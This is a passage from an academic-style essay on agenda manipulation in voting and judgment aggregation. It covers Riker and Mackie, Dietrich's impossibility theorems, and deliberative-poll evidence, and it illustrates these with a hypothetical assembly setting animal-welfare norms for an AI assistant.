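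The rest of Mackie's reply is empirical. He maintains that cycles are absent or trivial among ordinary voters, that nobody has demonstrated one in a real legislature, and that agenda control therefore has limited importance. Equal access to the agenda could deal with any agenda control that remains. Dowding reports that critics count only a dozen or so alleged cases of agenda manipulation in nearly 3,000 years of politics. Mackie examined them and concluded that in each case either no manipulation happened or the evidence for it is very weak.

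Dowding thinks this is the best part of Mackie's book, and agrees that it undermines the claim that manipulation is everywhere. But he objects that Mackie left out the flying club, apparently because he found the episode distasteful. The episode is a clear example of agenda manipulation, and it shows how much a manipulator gains from knowing more than the other members. Plott and Merlob's later experiment with subcommittees is further evidence that agenda control can succeed.

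Dowding's main answer is that Riker's theoretical point does not require manipulation to be common. Mackie favours the Borda count, which Dowding tests with a university reception that can serve only one drink. Five guests from the business school rank beer first and coffee second. Four teetotal theologians rank coffee first and beer last. With six drinks on the list, first place earns 5 points and last place earns 0:

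Coffee: 5 × 4 + 4 × 5 = 40

Beer: 5 × 5 + 4 × 0 = 25

An organiser who wants alcohol can add wine, gin, whisky and vodka. The business school ranks them just below beer and above coffee, while the theologians put them at the very bottom, beneath beer. First place now earns 9 points:

Coffee: 5 × 4 + 4 × 9 = 56

Beer: 5 × 9 + 4 × 4 = 61

Beer wins, although nobody has changed their mind about beer or coffee and none of the added drinks had a chance of winning. If the theologians see what the organiser is doing, they can reverse their ranking of the alcoholic drinks, which cuts beer's score to 45 and lets coffee win again. Beer beats every other drink in a two-way vote throughout, so there is never a majority cycle. So even if cycles never occurred, someone who controlled the list could change the result under some voting rules.

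This supports a weaker conclusion than Riker's. A result shows what a group chose from a particular list under a particular rule. That doesn't make it meaningless, because it may still be good evidence of what members want. Dowding compares voting with shopping, where someone who buys beer instead of champagne shows that they prefer beer given their budget, not that they would prefer it in all circumstances.

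### How often do cycles occur?

The most comprehensive evidence on elections favours Mackie. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) analysed surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, with more than 424,000 respondents. Most voters mark only one choice on a ballot, so they used survey answers about how much people liked each party or candidate on an 11-point scale. They turned these answers into rankings and compared every pair of options.

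The surveys showed no cycle in any of the 212 parliamentary elections. They showed one among the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011, but it disappeared when the survey was weighted to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Drawing 10,000 new samples from each survey tested whether chance had hidden a cycle. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, none of the samples contained one.

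Some voters did not have single-peaked preferences, because almost every possible ranking has some supporters in a large electorate. If all voters had had such preferences, cycles would have been impossible. According to Barbaro and Kurella, the important fact is that voters rarely rank a party last if it lies between two others on the left–right scale.

The Dutch election of 2017 shows how this prevents cycles even in a close contest. Among 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by only 15 votes, and the VVD beat the left-wing GroenLinks by only 8. D66 also beat GroenLinks, so a cycle would have appeared if both narrow results had been reversed. But the only strict ranking that helps to reverse both puts GroenLinks first, VVD second and D66 last, and just 50 respondents held it. Most other changes in the sample that helped to reverse one result would have left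 the other margin unchanged or widened it.

The same data give some support to a different point of Riker's, that the choice of voting rule can matter a great deal even when there is no cycle. The Condorcet winner became the largest party in only 61 percent of parliamentary elections held under proportional representation. In 2010, D66 would have beaten every other Dutch party in a two-way vote, yet it came sixth with 7 percent of the votes. Vicente Fox won the Mexican presidency in 2000, although the survey suggests he would have lost to each of his main rivals one-on-one. Rules that use voters' full rankings pick the same winner much more often. In these data, 93.4 percent of Borda winners were also Condorcet winners.

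These findings concern parties and candidates, and applying them to policies is a further step. Dowding points out that restricting the options can avoid cycles, and a ballot already does this by leaving out everyone who lacks the money or party support to stand. Ingham adds that a survey can compare every pair of options only if the list is short. A legislature dividing a budget has a practically infinite number of options, and there Plott's and McKelvey's theorems give good reason to expect that no policy beats all the others.

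Ingham also thinks Mackie misread those theorems in citing stable laboratory committees as evidence against them. The theorems describe what majorities prefer, not whether a group will keep replacing one policy with another.

The example of Hana, Ivan and Jo makes the dispute look smaller. Suppose their list contains only each member's ideal policy and the compromise (2, 1). The compromise beats each of the ideal policies, (1, 2), (2, 0) and (3, 1), by two votes to one, so it is a Condorcet winner even though the members disagree on two issues. This is closer to the situation that Barbaro and Kurella studied. In most of their elections, two or three underlying dimensions were needed to explain how people rated the parties, but the parties offered only a few combinations of positions. If members can propose any combination, they can propose (2.1, 1.2), which beats the compromise.

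Mackie has therefore shown that Riker's cases cannot support the claim that politicians regularly create and exploit cycles, and the election surveys suggest that such cycles are rare when people choose from a short list. But neither the cases nor the surveys show what would happen if someone could add options to the list after learning what the members wanted. So for an assembly on AI, the rules for proposing new packages are as important as the decision to put animals on the agenda.

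## Can a voting rule be made immune to the choice of questions?

A central bank's board must judge whether prices will rise. Its chair wants a yes but knows that most members think the answer is no. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, shows how the chair can get a yes without persuading anyone.

The chair of a three-member board drops the question about prices and instead asks whether the economy will grow and whether growth would bring inflation. One member says yes to both. Another thinks growth would bring inflation but expects no growth, and the third expects growth but no inflation from it. The board answers yes to each question by two votes to one, and together the answers imply that prices will rise, though only one member believes they will.

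The example comes from judgment aggregation, the theory of how to combine individuals' yes-or-no judgments on logically connected propositions into group judgments. Riker's politicians won by adding an issue or an option, whereas this chair changes only the questions asked about the same subject. Dietrich asked which voting rules could prevent this, and proved that on most agendas full protection requires a rule that almost nobody would accept. Among results on agenda control, this is the closest to a formal proof that a deliberation cannot be outcome-neutral.

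### Three questions about animal suffering

The same thing can happen in an assembly that sets norms for an AI assistant. Suppose Kira, Leo and Mona consider three propositions.

| Member | Animal suffering matters morally | If it matters, the assistant should mention it unprompted | The assistant should mention it unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kira | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leo | Yes | No | No |
| Mona | No | Yes | No |
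| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

Leo and Mona both oppose an assistant bringing up animal suffering unasked, but for different reasons. Leo thinks the suffering matters but still doesn't want the assistant to raise it. Mona thinks it doesn't matter, but accepts that if it did, the assistant should mention it.

If the organiser asks only whether the assistant should mention animal suffering unprompted, the assembly votes no. If the organiser asks only about the other two propositions, the assembly accepts both, which commits it to unprompted mentions. If the organiser asks about all three, the assembly contradicts itself, although each member is consistent. Neither of the shorter agendas looks rigged, since many meetings agree on principles before applying them and many others go straight to the decision.

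An organiser who wants a yes takes a slight risk by asking about the principle and the conditional. If the assembly had decided that animal suffering doesn't matter, its answers would have left open what the assistant should do. Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation*, describes a version without this risk. The organiser asks whether animal suffering matters, and whether the assistant should mention it unprompted if and only if it matters. Kira and Mona say yes to the second question and Leo says no, so the assembly again concludes that the assistant should mention animal suffering unprompted.

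The questions on another agenda are whether animal suffering matters and whether the assistant should mention it. Anyone who knows a member's answers to one pair of questions can work out the answers to the other, so the two agendas pose the same problem in different words. Yet the result is yes under one agenda and no under the other.

### Three kinds of immunity

Dietrich imagines a setter who can choose among various agendas, with a voting rule laid down for each, and defines three kinds of protection.

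Basic agenda-insensitivity means that a question gets the same verdict on every agenda that includes it. Majority voting has this property. For example, two of the three members oppose unprompted mentions, so the majority rejects them whatever else the organiser asks. The manipulators in the examples get around it by not asking the question they would lose.

Full agenda-insensitivity also covers verdicts that follow logically from the group's answers. If one agenda produces answers that imply unprompted mentions, no other agenda may produce answers that rule them out. Majority voting fails this test. Full insensitivity is the closest of the three to outcome-neutrality, but is narrower because it compares only verdicts on matters that both agendas settle. Keeping animals off the agenda altogether does not violate it, since the assembly then reaches no verdict on animals that another agenda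 could reverse.

Focal agenda-insensitivity protects only verdicts that every member supports. Suppose Kira wants the assistant to raise animal suffering when users ask for recipes, Leo when they ask about clothes, and Mona when they ask about pets, and each opposes the other two proposals. In three separate votes, each proposal loses by two to one, so the assistant raises the subject in none of these cases. If the organiser had instead asked whether it should do so in at least one of them, all three members would have said yes. Majority voting therefore also fails this test, even on questions that are logically independent and so cannot produce a contradiction.

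Dietrich worked out what each kind of protection requires. Basic insensitivity requires independence, meaning that the verdict on a question depends only on members' answers to that question. It also requires coherence between the rules for different agendas, meaning that when the setter adds questions, the rule for the longer agenda must still return the old verdicts for at least some answers members could give to the new questions. Full insensitivity extends independence to every verdict the agenda settles by implication, and extends coherence to agendas that settle more matters without repeating the same questions.

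If a group adopts any complete set of answers that all its members share, focal insensitivity requires it to respect implicit consensus. This means that when every member's answers imply something, the group's answers must imply it too. Dietrich shows that the group's answers must then always match some member's complete set of answers, though this can be a different member each time.

Requiring a rule to respect implicit consensus is demanding. Suppose three members rank four options, from best to worst, as ABCD, CBDA and DBAC. Under the Borda count, with three points for first place and none for last, B wins with 6 points and the others get 4 each. Many groups would welcome B as a compromise. But every member's ranking implies that B is second best, so a rule that respects implicit consensus can't put it first.

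### Why answers to other questions must not count

Dietrich gave a short proof in 2006 that a rule needs independence to be immune. Suppose a rule lets answers to other questions affect the verdict on some question. Then there are two situations in which the verdicts on that question differ even though each member gives the same answer to it in both. If the setter asks that question alone, the answers are the same in both situations, so the verdict must be too. This verdict contradicts the earlier one in one of the situations, and there the setter can reverse the result by deleting the other questions.

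For example, the assembly could always derive its verdict on unprompted mentions from its votes on the other two propositions. With the answers in the table, the verdict is yes. If Mona instead shared all of Leo's views, the assembly would reject the conditional and the verdict would be no. In both cases, one member supports unprompted mentions and two oppose them, so a separate vote on that question would give the same verdict each time.

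Dietrich and List (2026) criticise independence in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, asking why a group's judgment on one matter should ignore what members think about other matters that bear on it. But they also prove that without independence, a member can sometimes move a verdict in their own favour by misreporting their views. If the assembly derived its verdict from the other two propositions, for example, Mona could pretend to reject the conditional. The conditional would then fail, and the assistant would stay silent, as she wants.

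### What Dietrich proved

The central theorem of the 2016 paper applies to groups of at least three members. Each member may hold any complete and consistent set of answers, and the rule must always return such a set for the group. Dietrich proved that if the rule is also independent and respects every implicit consensus, one fixed member must dictate all the answers. The only exceptions are tiny or nested agendas, on which other rules can meet all the conditions.

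A tiny agenda has at most two questions. In a nested agenda, each proposition implies the next. In one of Dietrich's examples, a bank board considers whether prices will rise by at most 1 percent, at most 2 percent, and so on.

The animal-suffering table helps explain why a dictator appears. Under an independent rule, each question has its own list of groups whose support is enough to carry it. Suppose the same members accept two propositions and everyone else rejects both. All members then agree that the two have the same answer, so the group must answer both the same way. Supporters who can carry one can therefore carry the other. Dietrich shows that unless the agenda is nested, such links connect all its propositions and their negations, so the same groups can carry every question.

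Now suppose the support of any two members is enough for the group to accept a claim. In the table, Kira and Leo support the claim that animal suffering matters, and Kira and Mona support the conditional, so the group accepts both. To stay consistent, it must also accept unprompted mentions, which only Kira supports. So Kira's support alone is enough on that question, and therefore on every question. If some pair's support is not enough, the third member can defeat that pair, so one person again outweighs the other two.

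Dietrich derived three corollaries by combining this theorem and two earlier ones with the requirements for each kind of protection. The corollaries show where protection requires a dictator.

| Result | Protection required | Agendas on which one member must dictate | Do the three questions on animal suffering qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corollary 1 | Basic | Strongly connected | No |
| Corollary 2 | Full | More than one question | Yes |
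| Corollary 3 | Basic and focal | More than two questions, not nested | Yes |

Corollaries 1 and 3 assume that the group adopts any complete set of answers that all members share. Corollary 2 doesn't, and the only alternative it allows to a dictator is a rule that always returns the same answers whatever the members think. Each corollary also covers smaller agendas that the setter could have expanded into one of the kinds listed.

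An agenda is strongly connected if it meets two conditions. First, a chain of inferences leads from any proposition on the agenda, or its negation, to any other, where each step may use other propositions on the agenda as premises. Second, the agenda contains an inconsistent set of propositions that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed, and also if at least one pair of them is negated. The standard example is ranking three or more options, with propositions such as "N is better than L". If N is better than L and L is better than F, then N is better than F. For this agenda, the theorem behind Corollary 1 reduces to Arrow's theorem.

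The three questions on animal suffering are not strongly connected, because no chain leads from "the assistant should mention it" to "it matters". So a rule can provide basic protection without a dictator. For example, the assembly could require a unanimous vote to accept that animal suffering matters, and only one member's vote to accept each of the other two propositions. This rule treats members equally and never produces a contradiction.

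With the answers in the table, however, the assembly would conclude that animal suffering doesn't matter and that the assistant should mention it unprompted. No member holds both views, so the rule ignores an implicit consensus. Corollary 3 shows that every rule without a dictator fails either the basic or the focal test on this agenda.

The rule is also heavily biased towards some answers. Dietrich and List (2005), in *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation*, call a rule unbiased if it treats each proposition and its negation alike, as May's neutrality condition requires for a single vote. They prove that on most standard agendas, including one with the form of these three questions, an unbiased rule must be a dictatorship if it always gives complete and consistent answers and adopts any set of answers that all members share.

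Under these theorems, a rule fails if even one combination of opinions, however rare, would let some change of agenda reverse a verdict. Dietrich also leaves the setter's aims out of the model, so the results identify opportunities for manipulation but don't show that anyone will take them. The theorems assume that the setter is free to put a single question to the group on its own. An assembly can avoid these results by forbidding some agendas, but whoever chooses which ones to forbid then has some of the setter's power.

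### Points, runoffs and averages

The theorems cover every voting rule that meets their conditions, and reversals are easy to find under rules other than majority voting on propositions. Dowding's organiser changed the winner of a Borda count by adding four drinks, but one extra option can be enough. Suppose an assembly of five uses a Borda count to choose between always weighing animals' interests (F) and raising them only if the user asks (L). Three prefer F and two prefer L. With one point for first place and none for last, F wins by 3 points to 2.

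The organiser then adds the option of never raising animals' interests (N). The three supporters of F rank the options F, L, N, and the other two rank them L, N, F. First place now earns two points and second place one:

F: 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6

L: 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7

N: 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2

L wins, although nobody has changed their mind about F and L and everyone prefers L to the added option.

*An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) calls it a "spoiler effect" when removing losing candidates would change the winner. Its example is from an election under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices. In Alaska's August 2022 special election for the U.S. House, Nick Begich was eliminated first, and Mary Peltola then beat Sarah Palin. With Palin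 removed from the same ballots, Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,989 votes to 79,434.

Supporters of the Borda count see its sensitivity to other options as a strength. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) argues that a rule that looks only at pairs of options ignores the rest of each voter's ranking. A voter who ranks several options between two others may well care more about the difference between those two. In the assembly of five, though, the two supporters of L gained influence only because the organiser added an option that they ranked between L and F, and nothing suggests that they cared more than before.

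In the same example, F loses despite being the first choice of a majority. Fox and Bruyns recounted 421 U.S. ranked-choice elections under five versions of the Borda count and found such defeats rare or nonexistent, depending on the version. That is reassuring about ordinary elections, but less so about assemblies where the organiser can write the list of options with a result in mind.

Numerical answers raise the same difficulty. Dietrich and List imagine three experts who forecast a country's output per worker, number of workers and GDP, and agree that GDP is the product of the other two.

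| Expert | Output per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (millions) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | 3,016 |

If a ministry asks for GDP directly and takes the median, it gets 2,900 billion. If it asks for the other two figures and multiplies the medians, it gets 2,756 billion. With averages instead of medians, the first method gives 3,016 billion and the second gives 3,090 billion.

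Dietrich and List prove that this problem extends beyond medians and averages. When three or more quantities constrain one another in this way, no independent rule can guarantee consistent results and also treat members equally, treat rival sets of estimates equally, and keep its result when another member comes to agree with that result.

### Ways out and their costs

An assembly that answers only one question can use majority voting without risk of contradiction, but somebody has to choose the question. If the organiser asks Kira, Leo and Mona only about unprompted mentions, nobody learns that a majority thinks animal suffering matters. An organiser could try to include the lost issues by combining several into one question, but that allows what *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) calls a bundling attack, in which a setter merges issues to change the verdict. The council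 chair who offered the library and the swimming pool only as a package did much the same.

Nested questions on one scale allow more detail. Suppose Kira wants the assistant to mention animal suffering in 60 percent of relevant conversations, Leo in 10 percent and Mona in none. The organiser asks whether the figure should be at most 5 percent and whether it should be at most 20 percent. The majority answers no to the first and yes to the second, as Leo does. The majority will agree with Leo whatever thresholds the organiser chooses, because his figure is in the middle. Black's median voter theorem requires members' preferences to fit a line, but here the logic of the questions puts every possible set of answers in order.

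A scale gives basic and focal protection but not full protection. If the organiser asks whether the figure should be above 5 percent but no more than 20 percent, only Leo says yes and the proposal fails, even though the answers to the two threshold questions implied that it should pass. A scale also suits only some subjects, and the organiser still chooses what it measures. For example, a member who cares mainly about what the assistant says can't express that view on a scale of how often it mentions animals.

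A group could also leave some questions unanswered. Dietrich and List (2006), in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, study groups that may do this but must accept whatever follows from what they have accepted. If the rule applies the same test to every proposition and adopts any set of answers that all members share, then on most standard agendas there must be a fixed set of oligarchs, and the group accepts exactly what all of them accept. If members have equal influence, everyone is an oligarch, so the rule requires unanimity. Under unanimity, Kira, Leo and Mona would reach no verdict on any of their three questions, and the default would apply.

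A less drastic rule is to accept a proposition only if more than two-thirds support it. This prevents contradictions among three propositions, because any three groups of that size share at least one member, who would have to accept all three contradictory propositions. But the group may then fail to accept what its own answers imply. In an assembly of nine, seven members could accept that animal suffering matters and seven could accept the conditional, while only five support unprompted mentions. If asked directly about unprompted mentions, the assembly would reach no verdict, but its answers to the other two questions would imply a yes. The choice of questions still matters, although it can no longer turn an explicit no into an implied yes.

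Dietrich's 2006 paper proposes limiting independence to certain propositions, the premises, and deriving everything else from the votes on them. This works if the premises are logically independent of one another, but someone must still choose them. Kira, Leo and Mona accept unprompted mentions if the premises are the principle and the "exactly if" link, but reject them if the premises are the principle and the direct question.

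Finally, members' actual opinions may not produce the problem. Suppose one can line members up so that, on every proposition, all supporters stand on one side and all opponents on the other. The majority's answers then match those of the middle member, so they are consistent. The answers in the table do not fit such a line, but they would if Mona adopted Leo's views. The direct question and the other two would then both lead to a no. An organiser can't guarantee this pattern, and may not know whether it holds until members have voted.

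Large groups might do better on questions that have a correct answer. Dietrich and List show that if members judge independently and are each more likely than not to be right on every yes-or-no question, the chance that majority voting gives inconsistent answers falls towards zero as the group grows, because the correct answers are consistent with each other. They call the assumptions behind this result very unrealistic. The result is also of little use to an assembly whose members disagree about values, unless one thinks that moral questions have correct answers and that members tend to find them.

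### What happens if the questions change people's minds?

Dietrich's theorems all assume that each member has a view on every proposition and keeps it whichever questions the setter chooses. Dietrich points out that if the agenda also affected members' views, the setter would have further ways to manipulate the result.

In a real assembly, Leo might vote that animal suffering matters, see the conditional pass, and begin to doubt his opposition to unprompted mentions. Mona might hear Leo's reasons for rejecting the conditional and adopt them, even if she still thinks animal suffering doesn't matter. If she did, the majority would reject both the conditional and unprompted mentions, and the contradiction would disappear. If the organiser had asked only the direct question, Leo and Mona might have had no reason to reconsider.

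## Does discussion before the vote remove the agenda's influence?

If Leo or Mona can change their minds during the discussion, theorems that assume fixed views may matter less than they seem to. Some political theorists have argued that discussion changes views in a way that prevents majority cycles, which would leave a chair with little to gain from choosing the order of votes. The evidence partly supports this argument. But organisers decide how a discussion starts, who leads it and what the briefing papers emphasise, and these choices can influence the result before anyone votes.

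### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

David Miller argued in *Deliberative Democracy and Social Choice* (1992) that discussion tends to make preferences single-peaked, which would make deliberative democracy less vulnerable to the problems of social choice theory than a democracy that only adds up votes. John Dryzek and Christian List made a similar case in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003). Members only have to agree on what they are disagreeing about, not on the answer, which large groups rarely agree on.

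*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) explains the process with a choice between coal, natural gas and wind power. First, people come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment. Next, they learn where each option lies on that scale. In this example, coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and gas is in between. Finally, each person picks a favourite and ranks the other options by how far they are from it.

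If everyone does this, nobody ranks gas last. Someone who likes coal best prefers gas to wind, someone who likes wind best prefers gas to coal, and someone who likes gas best may rank the other two either way. Of the six possible rankings, only these four are single-peaked on the line from coal to wind. Under Black's theorem, an odd number of people with single-peaked preferences can't produce a cycle. List's *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (2017) adds that they have nothing to gain from voting strategically under majority rule.

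The same process could break the cycle in the three-member assembly on animals, which had to choose between silence (N), a limited rule (L) and always weighing animals' interests (F). If discussion persuades all three members that the question is how much weight animals should get, the third might stop ranking L last, which would end the cycle.

Even Riker accepted that a shared view of the political dimension would guarantee consistent majorities, though he expected this only on "issues of minor importance".

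### What happened in deliberative polls

List, Luskin and colleagues tested the idea with data from deliberative polls, a format that James Fishkin developed. The organisers interview a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing materials. The participants spend a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts, then answer the interview questions again.

The study used nine polls in which participants ranked three to five options on a total of 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas and the future of the British monarchy. For each issue, the researchers found the left-to-right order of the options that fitted the most participants and calculated their share of the group. With three options and no ties, some order always fits at least two-thirds of a group, the same share as in the three-member assembly. The minimum falls to one-third with four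 options and two-fifteenths with five.

On average, the share rose by about 10 percentage points. It rose more on issues that had received little public attention before the poll, and among people who could answer more factual questions at the end.

| Earlier public attention | Issues | Share before | Average change (points) | Change among less informed | Change among better informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
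| Low | 7 | 49% | +14.1 | +13.3 | +20.9 |
| Moderate | 3 | 31% | +11.6 | +10.3 | +13.0 |
| High | 3 | 75% | −0.6 | −10.6 | +8.1 |

(The last two columns cover only the ten issues for which the polls had asked enough factual questions.)

The largest rise, from 52 to 80 percent, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share their property-tax revenue. The four options had a natural order, from full local control to compulsory sharing. Discussion also changed the Condorcet winner on this issue, from state incentives for sharing to voluntary agreements between towns.

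First choices became more concentrated on only four of the 13 issues, and on average they became slightly more spread out, so people did not simply converge on the same answer. The New Haven poll also gives some evidence that the discussion itself made preferences more single-peaked. Half the participants discussed tax sharing first and the other half the local airport. In each half, preferences on tax sharing became more single-peaked largely or entirely while that half was discussing it.

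The study is weaker evidence about cycles than about single-peakedness. All 13 issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after the discussion, so there was no cycle among the leading options to remove. The polls do show movement towards single-peakedness, which should make cycles less likely. In a million randomly generated sets of preferences over three options, List, Luskin and colleagues found that a Condorcet winner was more likely to exist when more people's preferences fitted a single order.

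However, *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) shows that one voter whose ranking does not fit the shared line can be enough to produce a cycle. For example, in an assembly of 101 members, 50 rank the options N, L, F, another 50 rank them L, F, N, and one ranks them F, N, L. All but the last member fit the line N, L, F. Yet N beats L by 51 to 50, L beats F by 100 to 1, and F beats N by 51 to 50. Such an even split would be unusual, but a chair who knew about it could get any of the three options adopted by choosing the order of votes.

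In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy also conclude, partly from computer simulations, that the usual account of how discussion prevents cycles needs qualifying.

### The agreed dimension can decide the winner

A group that agrees on a dimension has often also settled which option will win. The three members could see their choice as being about how much weight animals should get, or equally about how far an AI system should depart from its user's request. The limited rule (L) departs least, because the system raises animals' interests only when the user asks. Silence (N) departs from the request whenever a user does ask. Constant weighing (F) departs from it whenever animals are affected and the user hasn't asked, which is probably much more often. The order on this dimension is therefore L, N, F.

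| Agreed dimension | Order | First member | Second member | Third member | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight given to animals | N–L–F | N, L, F | L, F, N | F, L, N | L |
| Departure from the user's request | L–N–F | N, L, F | L, N, F | F, N, L | N |

Either dimension removes the cycle by swapping one member's second and third choices. All three members keep their favourites, but the assembly adopts a limited rule under one dimension and silence under the other. With three options, the middle one always wins if everyone's preferences fit the agreed order and neither end option is the favourite of a majority. An organiser who wants N therefore does not need to control the order of votes. A briefing paper framed around how closely the system should follow users' requests might be enough.

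This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Both dimensions are reasonable, and an organiser with no view about animals still has to choose how to begin the briefing.

*Questions as cognitive filters* (Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2025) gives a general model of this stage. Each member starts with a set of questions they consider relevant, and treats two outcomes as equivalent if the answers to those questions are the same for both. For example, a member who cares only about user requests would see no difference between two rules that follow requests equally well but treat animals differently. During the discussion, the members' sets of questions combine into a common one, and the group's decision depends on how they combine.

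The deliberative polls show that the dimension can change during a discussion. The order of options that fitted the most participants changed on eight of the 13 issues. The Condorcet winner also changed on eight, and six issues saw both changes. For example, at the start of a poll held before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, a directly elected president was the middle option and the Condorcet winner. By the end, a president appointed by parliament was both.

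The table seems to show this pattern, but the result probably has a simpler explanation. The number of participants whose first choice was an appointed president rose from 69 to 209, a clear majority, so that option would have won wherever it came in the order. The study shows that participants' earlier views do not fix the dimension, but it did not compare different briefings on the same issue, so it cannot show how much influence organisers have over the dimension.

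Agreeing on one dimension can also exclude concerns that members had before the discussion. The second member originally ranked silence last, perhaps because refusing to discuss animals with someone who asks seems dishonest. If the group agrees that the issue is how often the system departs from requests, it may no longer consider that concern. List reports a related argument, made by the political theorist David van Mill in 1996, that open discussion may leave the paradoxes of social choice in place, while rules strict enough to prevent them may restrict participants' freedom and equality.

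Another objection is that many issues do not fit on one line. List replies that conditions weaker than single-peaked preferences also prevent cycles. One, which Amartya Sen identified in 1966, is that any three options include one that nobody ranks first, nobody ranks second, or nobody ranks last. This makes stable majorities easier to reach without everyone having to accept the same dimension. But List notes that it is harder to explain why discussion would produce this pattern than why it would produce single-peaked preferences.

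### First drafts and other options

Even when all members already agree on the dimension, their starting point can affect where they finish. *Anchored Sequential Deliberation* (Tu and Goel, 2026) models a group that revises a draft in rounds. Each round, two randomly chosen members negotiate a new version, and the old one stands if they can't agree. The options lie on a line, so there are no cycles. But members hesitate to make large changes to an existing text, so they take positions closer to the current draft, which Tu and Goel call anchoring. Their example is a professor who writes the first draft of a laboratory's rules and leaves students to revise it.

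If two members' ideal points are *U* and *V* and the current draft is *O*, the next draft is

(1 − λ) × median(*U*, *V*, *O*) + λ*O*,

where λ measures the strength of anchoring, from 0 for none to just below 1. Suppose the draft has an AI assistant mention animal suffering in 20 percent of relevant conversations, and the two members want 60 and 90 percent. Without anchoring they move the figure to 60 percent. If λ is 0.8, they move it only to 28 percent.

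The first draft's influence fades, but anchoring slows this. Suppose two assemblies choose the same pairs of members in the same order but start from drafts at opposite ends of the scale. Tu and Goel's results imply that, without anchoring, the expected gap between the assemblies' drafts after ten rounds is at most 0.1 percent of the scale. With λ at 0.8, it is between 11 and 35 percent. After enough rounds, however, anchoring makes the outcome more stable and never raises the expected distance between the outcome and what members want. An assembly that meets for a few weekends may not have enough rounds to benefit. The results do not show how strong anchoring is in real assemblies.

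First speakers may have a similar advantage. Tu and Goel cite models by Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2020) and by Braun and colleagues (2025) in which the outcome of a discussion can disproportionately reflect the first speakers' preferences, even when all participants are rational.

A theorem List proved in 2011 suggests that the options under discussion matter too. List models a discussion as a rule that turns members' initial rankings of the options into their final ones. The rule must work for any initial rankings, produce proper rankings, preserve unanimous agreement, and not make members always ignore their own starting views. If there are more than two options, and members' final views on any two must depend only on their initial views on those two, the only such rule is one under which nobody ever changes their mind.

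So if a discussion changes minds and meets the other conditions, members' views on A and B must sometimes depend on what they thought of C. List finds this plausible, since people do learn about one option by considering another. But by the same reasoning that Dietrich applied to voting rules, it also allows the agenda setter to influence the outcome. There must be two groups that start with the same views on A and B and end with different ones because they disagree about C. If the agenda setter leaves C out, and members' views on A and B then develop only from their earlier views on those two, both groups will reach the same conclusion. At least one of them will therefore reach a different conclusion from the one it would have reached if C had been discussed.

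Discussion may also fail to resolve a cycle. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) models agents who influence one another's preferences. When there are no ties, the only option that can attract the whole group is the one that beats all others after each agent's preferences are weighted by influence. If the weighted comparison produces a cycle, no option attracts the group. In this model, whoever arranges who listens to whom can therefore affect whether the group settles and what it settles on.

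### Discussion leaders and moderators

Experiments have tested more directly whether the people who run discussions influence the results. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) describes one by Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) in São Tomé and Príncipe, where the United Nations Development Programme had organised a national deliberation on economic priorities. Discussion leaders were randomly selected from a pool of civil society leaders and public officials, and some led more than one randomly assigned group. If leaders made no difference, groups with the same leader should have been no more alike than other groups. But differences between leaders accounted for over a third of the variation in results, and groups' answers correlated with their leaders' own preferences.

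Spada and Vreeland ran their own experiment in 2007 with 107 students in a political science class at Yale. The students discussed the course requirements in groups of about five and then took binding votes. The moderator stayed neutral in some groups and argued for one of the options in others. The students did not know they were in an experiment.

In the neutral groups, 83 percent of students voted for three short papers and 17 percent for one short paper and a final paper. A moderator who argued for the three short papers raised support for them by 14 points, and one who argued for the alternative raised support for it by 20.5 points. In the second discussion, 94 percent of students in the neutral groups preferred a midterm and a final exam on the later material to a single final exam on the whole course. Support for the majority option fell by 19.8 points when the moderator argued against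 it.

These effects weren't large enough to change which option had a majority, but a shift of 20 points would decide most close votes. The moderators endorsed an option and also gave an argument for it, so the experiment couldn't separate the effects of the two. Students may have been responding to a good argument, which deliberation should allow, or they may have been deferring to the person running the meeting, which would mean the moderator had a power that other participants lacked.

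Other evidence suggests that discussions can avoid this problem. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues invited a nationally representative sample of Tanzanian voters to discuss how the country should use its newly discovered natural gas. Deliberation increased support for independent oversight of gas revenues and for selling gas abroad instead of subsidising it at home. The researchers found no evidence that facilitators or other group members caused these changes.

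The moderators' role may explain the difference. Fishkin worked on the Tanzanian study, and his deliberative polls use moderators trained to intervene as little as possible and not to steer participants towards any option. The leaders in São Tomé were public figures who may well have cared about the result. Spada and Vreeland say that many participatory budgets and development projects also use moderators who can express views. One of the two researchers attended budget meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, and saw moderators interrupt, shout, set the agenda strategically and even threaten participants. Training moderators to be neutral guards against one kind of influence, but it doesn't affect the briefing papers or the list of options, which every group receives.

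### When discussion weakens framing

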